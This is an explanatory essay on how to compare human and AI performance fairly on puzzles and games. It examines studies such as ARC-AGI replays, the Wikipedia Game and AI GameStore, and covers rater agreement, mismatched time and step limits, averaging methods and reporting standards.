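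- **Correct and intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle was meant to test.
- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the examples for some other reason.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

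OpenAI's o3, working from text and able to run code, solved 75.6% of the puzzles, about the same as the 73% that people solved from pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. This suggests that people and o3 solved the puzzles differently despite their similar scores.

The size of the difference is less certain. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. In the unlikely case that all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be about a quarter, close to o3's. People also never saw the numbers that misled some models, and nobody has tested whether people would use them.

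Humans and models can't be compared on wrong answers, because the earlier study that supplied the human data collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle. When o3 worked from pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Some of its wrong grids therefore came with the right rule, and a score based on grids alone understated how often it had identified the rule.

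A single explanation is also a poor guide to how a model usually solves a given puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles. The overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed, but only 54% to 56% of the puzzles got the same label all three times. So the labels can support a claim about how often a model uses unintended rules, but not about how it solves a particular puzzle.

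### ARC Prize's reading of 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' moves and reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common problem was that a model recognized an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, Opus recognized by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. Both models also mistook new games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat. Its moves followed consistently from this mistaken idea, though a person watching only the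 moves might have called them random.

The third problem was that a model could pass a level by accident. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to finish despite the mistake, but on the second level the same mistake led Opus to keep clicking on the targets, and it never recovered. If the researchers had examined only failed levels, they would have missed where the error began.

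ARC Prize concludes that Opus settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories and committed to none. This may be right, but their reasoning came from different setups. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe how it interpreted the game. That encouragement may well lead a model to produce more theories. ARC Prize would need to run Opus in the same mode to rule out this explanation.

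ARC Prize also gives no counts for the three problems and no matching analysis of people. Its categories are useful for deciding what to look for. To measure how often each problem occurs, or whether it is less common in people, someone would need to settle the definitions first and then apply them to new games played by both people and models.

### Labelling moves reliably

Researchers should write down the categories, with examples and an order of priority, before they see who won. Otherwise their definitions may end up fitting one group's mistakes. The order of priority matters because some moves fit two categories. For example, if a player in B1 types "C2", the move is both illegal and a sensible attempt to reach the safest room.

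A program can apply the categories that depend only on the rules and the clues. Human coders are needed to judge such things as whether a player was exploring or had misunderstood a message, and they shouldn't know whether the player was a person or a model. This is easy to hide for moves, because a list of room codes looks the same from either, but harder for explanations. In the puzzle study, people wrote more often about objects and shapes, and models about cells, rows and values, so a coder could often have guessed which had written a rule. Rewriting the explanations in a common style would help, but could also change their meaning.

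At least two coders should label the same sample independently. The share of labels on which they agree can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Beger and colleagues had four people independently label 192 rules. On average, two coders agreed on 84.8% of the rules, and the average kappa was 0.70. Together, these figures imply that two coders would have agreed on about half the rules by chance.

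Coders agree by chance much more often when most moves are logical. Suppose two coders each call 90% of moves logical. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of moves (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Labels with such low reliability would be weak evidence that models make more illogical moves than people.

Researchers also have to decide what to divide the errors by. A player who meets the ghost on the second move has had little time to make mistakes, while a careful player may make a dozen moves and get one wrong. A contradicted move is possible only when the clues have already ruled a move out. Here are invented results for 100 games by people and 100 by a model:

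| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves made | 900 | 300 |
| Chances to make a contradicted move | 300 | 30 |
| Contradicted moves | 30 | 15 |
| Errors per 100 moves | 3.3 | 5 |
| Errors per 100 chances | 10 | 50 |

People made twice as many illogical moves as the model in total, but the model made them five times as often when the clues could rule something out. Their error rates per move look fairly similar because most of the model's games ended before the clues reached that point.

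Even the last row compares slightly different groups, because only players who survive the early moves get these chances, and the people who do may be the more careful ones. Researchers can avoid this by giving every person and every copy of the model the same set of unfinished games, each with its full record of moves and messages, and asking for the next move. One game could stop in B1 just after the message about the ghost and the key, and another in B1 after the player has seen nothing in C2. Everyone then has the same chances to make each kind of mistake, though they must work from clues that someone else collected.

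## Checking a published comparison

Readers can work out which conclusions a paper's evidence supports if the paper contains enough detail, but many papers leave too much out.

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist they based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

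*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers that introduced 101 tests in which a model answers questions about pictures. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, 28 didn't give the number of participants, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then tested how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they answered 67% correctly, and 13 of 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81% correctly, and only six models beat them. The 80-millisecond limit is extreme, and few researchers would show people a picture so briefly. But even with unlimited viewing, reading the question before the picture instead of after it raised accuracy from 76% to 81%.

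One of the ten tests, V\*, consists of questions about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 99%, but people in the new study averaged at most 61%, and guessing would give 50%. They couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

When a detail is missing, a reader can't tell which of these human scores to expect. As Kang and colleagues point out, the omission doesn't show that the researchers were careless.

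### What to look for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its questions about human baselines also work for games:

| STREAM asks for | In a game, look for |
|---|---|
| The number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them | The number of different people as well as the number of plays, and whether they had played before |
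| Human results, with a measure of uncertainty | Whether the average includes people who gave up, and whether the error bars count people or plays |
| Differences between the human test and the model's test | Limits on time and moves, what each side saw, retries and illegal moves |
| How the researchers got people to perform | Pay, instructions and practice |

STREAM requires these facts even if someone else ran the human test. Otherwise, a paper could repeat a human score from an earlier paper without the conditions that produced it. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

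Labels such as "expert" need checking too. *GameWorld* (2026), a test with 34 video games, compares models with a "novice" and an "expert". According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the novice and expert scores each come from one person.

STREAM grades only how a study is reported, so a bad comparison can get full marks if its developers describe it openly. The reader still has to ask which side benefits from each difference in how the humans and the model were tested, and whether the effect could be large enough to change the conclusion. A difference that helps the losing side makes the result more convincing.

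### Nine people play the Wikipedia Game

In the Wikipedia Game, a player starts at one article and tries to reach another by following links. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, tested 26 models on randomly chosen pairs of articles. They concluded that no model significantly outperformed people, and that the best models had comparable success but took more steps.

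The human results come from nine people who played 109 games on English Wikipedia. The paper doesn't report who they were or whether they had played before. They played about 12 games each, so they could improve with practice, while the models started fresh each game.

Hickey and colleagues show the human success rate in a chart but don't give the number. Suppose it was 70%. If all 109 games were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about nine points either way. If success rates varied among the nine people with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 13. GPT-4o, one of the best models, played only 100 games, so its score is uncertain too. To be statistically significant, the gap between GPT-4o and people would have to reach about 12 points if the games were independent, or 16 if people varied that much. A true gap of ten points in either direction would therefore probably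 not have shown up as significant.

The players also reported their own results, which inflates the human success rate if anyone left out a loss. If the nine players reported 76 wins in 109 games but each left out one loss, their true success rate would be 64%, not 70%.

### Ten minutes or a hundred steps

People had ten minutes per game, while models had 100 steps, each a move to another article. Someone who spends 15 seconds on each article can take only 40 steps in ten minutes, so the models probably had the more generous limit.

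We can roughly estimate how much this matters. GPT-4o reached the target in 71% of its games, and in those games it took an average of 21.6 more steps than the shortest route. Hickey and colleagues found that the models' extra steps fit a geometric distribution, the pattern that results if the game has the same chance of ending at every extra step. The share of GPT-4o's successes with at most 35 extra steps would then be

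1 − (21.6 ÷ 22.6)³⁶ = 80%

If the shortest route has five links, a 40-step limit would have cut its success rate from 71% to about 57%.

The limits have the opposite effect on the comparison of steps. A person who needs 60 steps will probably run out of time, so the human average excludes that game, but a model's average includes its 60-step successes. With a 40-step limit, GPT-4o's average would have fallen from 21.6 extra steps to about 13. The time limit could therefore explain much of the reported difference in efficiency.

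Hickey and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by looking at the whole pattern of extra steps, not just the average. Their formula describes a player who has to find *n* correct moves and succeeds at each try with probability *p*. The probability of *x* wasted steps is

C(*x* + *n* − 1, *x*) × (1 − *p*)^*x* × *p*^*n*

For the models, the best value of *n* was about 1, as if a single difficult move decided the whole game. For people it was about 3. The time limit was most likely to cut off long games, so the researchers also tried treating every human game with more than ten extra steps as unknown, which raised the value for people to about 4.5. That estimate was very uncertain, but a value of 1 fitted significantly worse.

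This test also treats the 109 games as independent. But mixing strong and weak players should spread out the number of extra steps and lower *n*, so differences between the nine people don't easily explain the higher value.

### What each side could see and do

The language models saw the target's title and summary and a list of link titles, but not the text of the current article. People played on the website WikiSpeedrun, where they could presumably read the article around each link, which gives them an advantage.

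Another part of the study suggests how much the missing text could matter. Half of the 26 models were sentence embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. At each step, the program chose the link whose numbers were closest to the target's. The study tested six of these models once with summaries of the linked articles and once with only their titles. Without the summaries, their success rates on English Wikipedia fell by five to 36 percentage points. Chatbots can probably infer more about an article from its title, so their success rates may fall less.

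The software also stopped models from returning to an article they had already visited. The paper mentions no such rule for people. The rule helps models that would otherwise keep revisiting the same articles, but it also stops them from going back to a useful article to try another link.

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) let models revisit pages in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* and found that models that looped more often won fewer games. The models usually wrote that they had already visited a page, but kept looping. Hard games could cause both the loops and the losses, so this result doesn't show what effect banning revisits would have. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) reports that an enhancement that apparently avoids loops raised one program's success from three games in ten to all ten.

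Two other rules probably matter less. A model that named a link that didn't exist got up to four more tries, which didn't count as steps. This is reasonable because people can't click on a link that isn't there. The GPT models also received at most 500 links per article, and the other language models at most 200, but few articles have that many.

In contrast, the way Ziomek and colleagues shortened their lists could matter a lot. If a page had more than 50 links, as 29% did, their software kept the 50 closest to the target. The model wasn't told this, but on a page with 500 links the software had removed the 450 least useful choices. Hickey and colleagues note that people didn't show the same advantage in steps in Ziomek's study, and suggest that its games were too easy, since people failed only 1.5% of them. The shortened lists may also help explain the difference, if people had to search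 the full ones.

### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| No model significantly outperformed people | True of these results, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable gap |
| The best models had comparable success | True only under these rules, since different limits or more text could move the models' scores by ten points or more |
| People took fewer steps on average | True of the games that each side finished, but the time limit may explain much of the gap |
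| People and models differ in how they play | Better supported, because the pattern of extra steps still differed after the researchers allowed for the time limit |
| Some embedding models beat many of the language models | True when the embedding models see summaries and the language models see only titles |

The last row shows that unequal information can also affect a comparison between models. The embedding model E5-Small succeeded in 53% of games using summaries, while the largest Llama model succeeded in 47% using only titles. When the embedding models also used only titles, E5-Small succeeded in 17% of games and the best of the six succeeded in 42%.

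The best-supported claim in Hickey and colleagues' conclusion is that the ranking of models changes between languages and academic fields, which involves no comparison with people. For example, E5-Small did slightly better than another embedding model, AllMPNetBase, on English Wikipedia (53% against 50%), but much worse on a network of physics papers (41% against 63%). Both models had the same kind of information and played many games.

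The claims about how people compare with models also apply only to the models in the study. The paper appeared in October 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini, which had the highest success rate, from January 2025. Their results don't show whether the best current models beat people at this game.

### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *AI GAMESTORE*. They used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, and improved each one until a human tester found it playable and engaging. They recruited 106 people online, and each person played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each, so the human median for a game comes from about 11 people.

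Seven models played every game three times. The harness paused the game after each second of play, showed the model screenshots and its own notes, and asked it to choose key presses for each fifth of the next second. The pauses favour the models because they could think for as long as they needed, and they typically took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish. However, people have the advantage of being able to react to something that happens halfway through a second, when the model has already chosen its keys.

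To check whether slow reactions caused the gap, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little precise timing. The models did about as badly on those games as on the others. This is good evidence that reaction speed isn't the whole explanation, though those games may be harder in other ways, such as by needing more planning. A more direct test would let the model choose again every fifth of a second in the same games.

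According to the abstract, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. An appendix contradicts this for two of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median score was 12.4% of the human median and GPT-5.2's was 10.7%, so each must have scored above 10% on at least half the games.

The 10% figure better describes the models' overall scores, which are geometric means. To get a geometric mean, we multiply the 100 game scores together and take the hundredth root. Scores near zero pull it down sharply, so the researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. Suppose a model scores 25% of the human median on 65 games and nothing on the other 35:

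| Way of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Ordinary average | 16% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros counted as 1% | 8% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros counted as 0.1% | 4% |

This model resembles the real ones, which made almost no progress on about a third of the games and mostly scored between 10% and 30% on the rest. "About 8% of human performance" is one reasonable summary, but it depends partly on using 1% as the minimum.

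As on ARC-AGI-3, a real person wouldn't score 100% by this method. Someone who matched the median in nine games out of ten and scored nothing in the tenth would get 63%. Readers would have a better human figure if each participant were scored the same way as the models.

None of this closes the gap between the models and the median player, which remained large even though the models had much more time to think. The result supports a claim about the first two minutes of simple keyboard games that testers had adjusted to suit people much better than it supports the paper's wider claims about general intelligence.

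All seven models date from 2025, so the scores may also be badly out of date. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 became badly outdated within six months.

### When full matching costs too much

Researchers who build a benchmark may reply that matching everything is impractical, since they may need to test dozens of models and a human study takes money and months of work. The objection is serious for tasks that need experts for days at a time.

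For short games, though, some of the most useful changes would take little money or work. Hickey and colleagues could count the models' successes within 40 steps in the games they have already recorded. They could also pay 100 people to play one game each. Ten minutes each at $15 an hour, the rate in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, would cost $250 before the recruitment website's fees. Building a version of the game that shows people only the link titles would take more work, but it would remove the largest difference between what the people and the models saw.

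When researchers can't match the conditions, they can make a smaller claim. *DiG-bench* checked that at least one person beat each of its 70 games on a first attempt. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. One human success per game is enough to show that the model failed 20 games that a person can beat without having played them before, but it doesn't show how the model compares with an average person.

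Some claims don't need a human score. *DiG-bench* also tested Gemini with the rules of each game provided, and it beat 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules. The games and the model were the same, so most of Gemini's failures came from not working out the rules rather than an inability to play by them.

A paper can also keep an imperfect human comparison if its conclusion states the conditions of the comparison. For the Wikipedia Game, the conclusion could be: "Nine people with ten minutes per game and the best models with 100 steps per game had similar success rates, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of ten points." Readers can then see what a better study would have to change.
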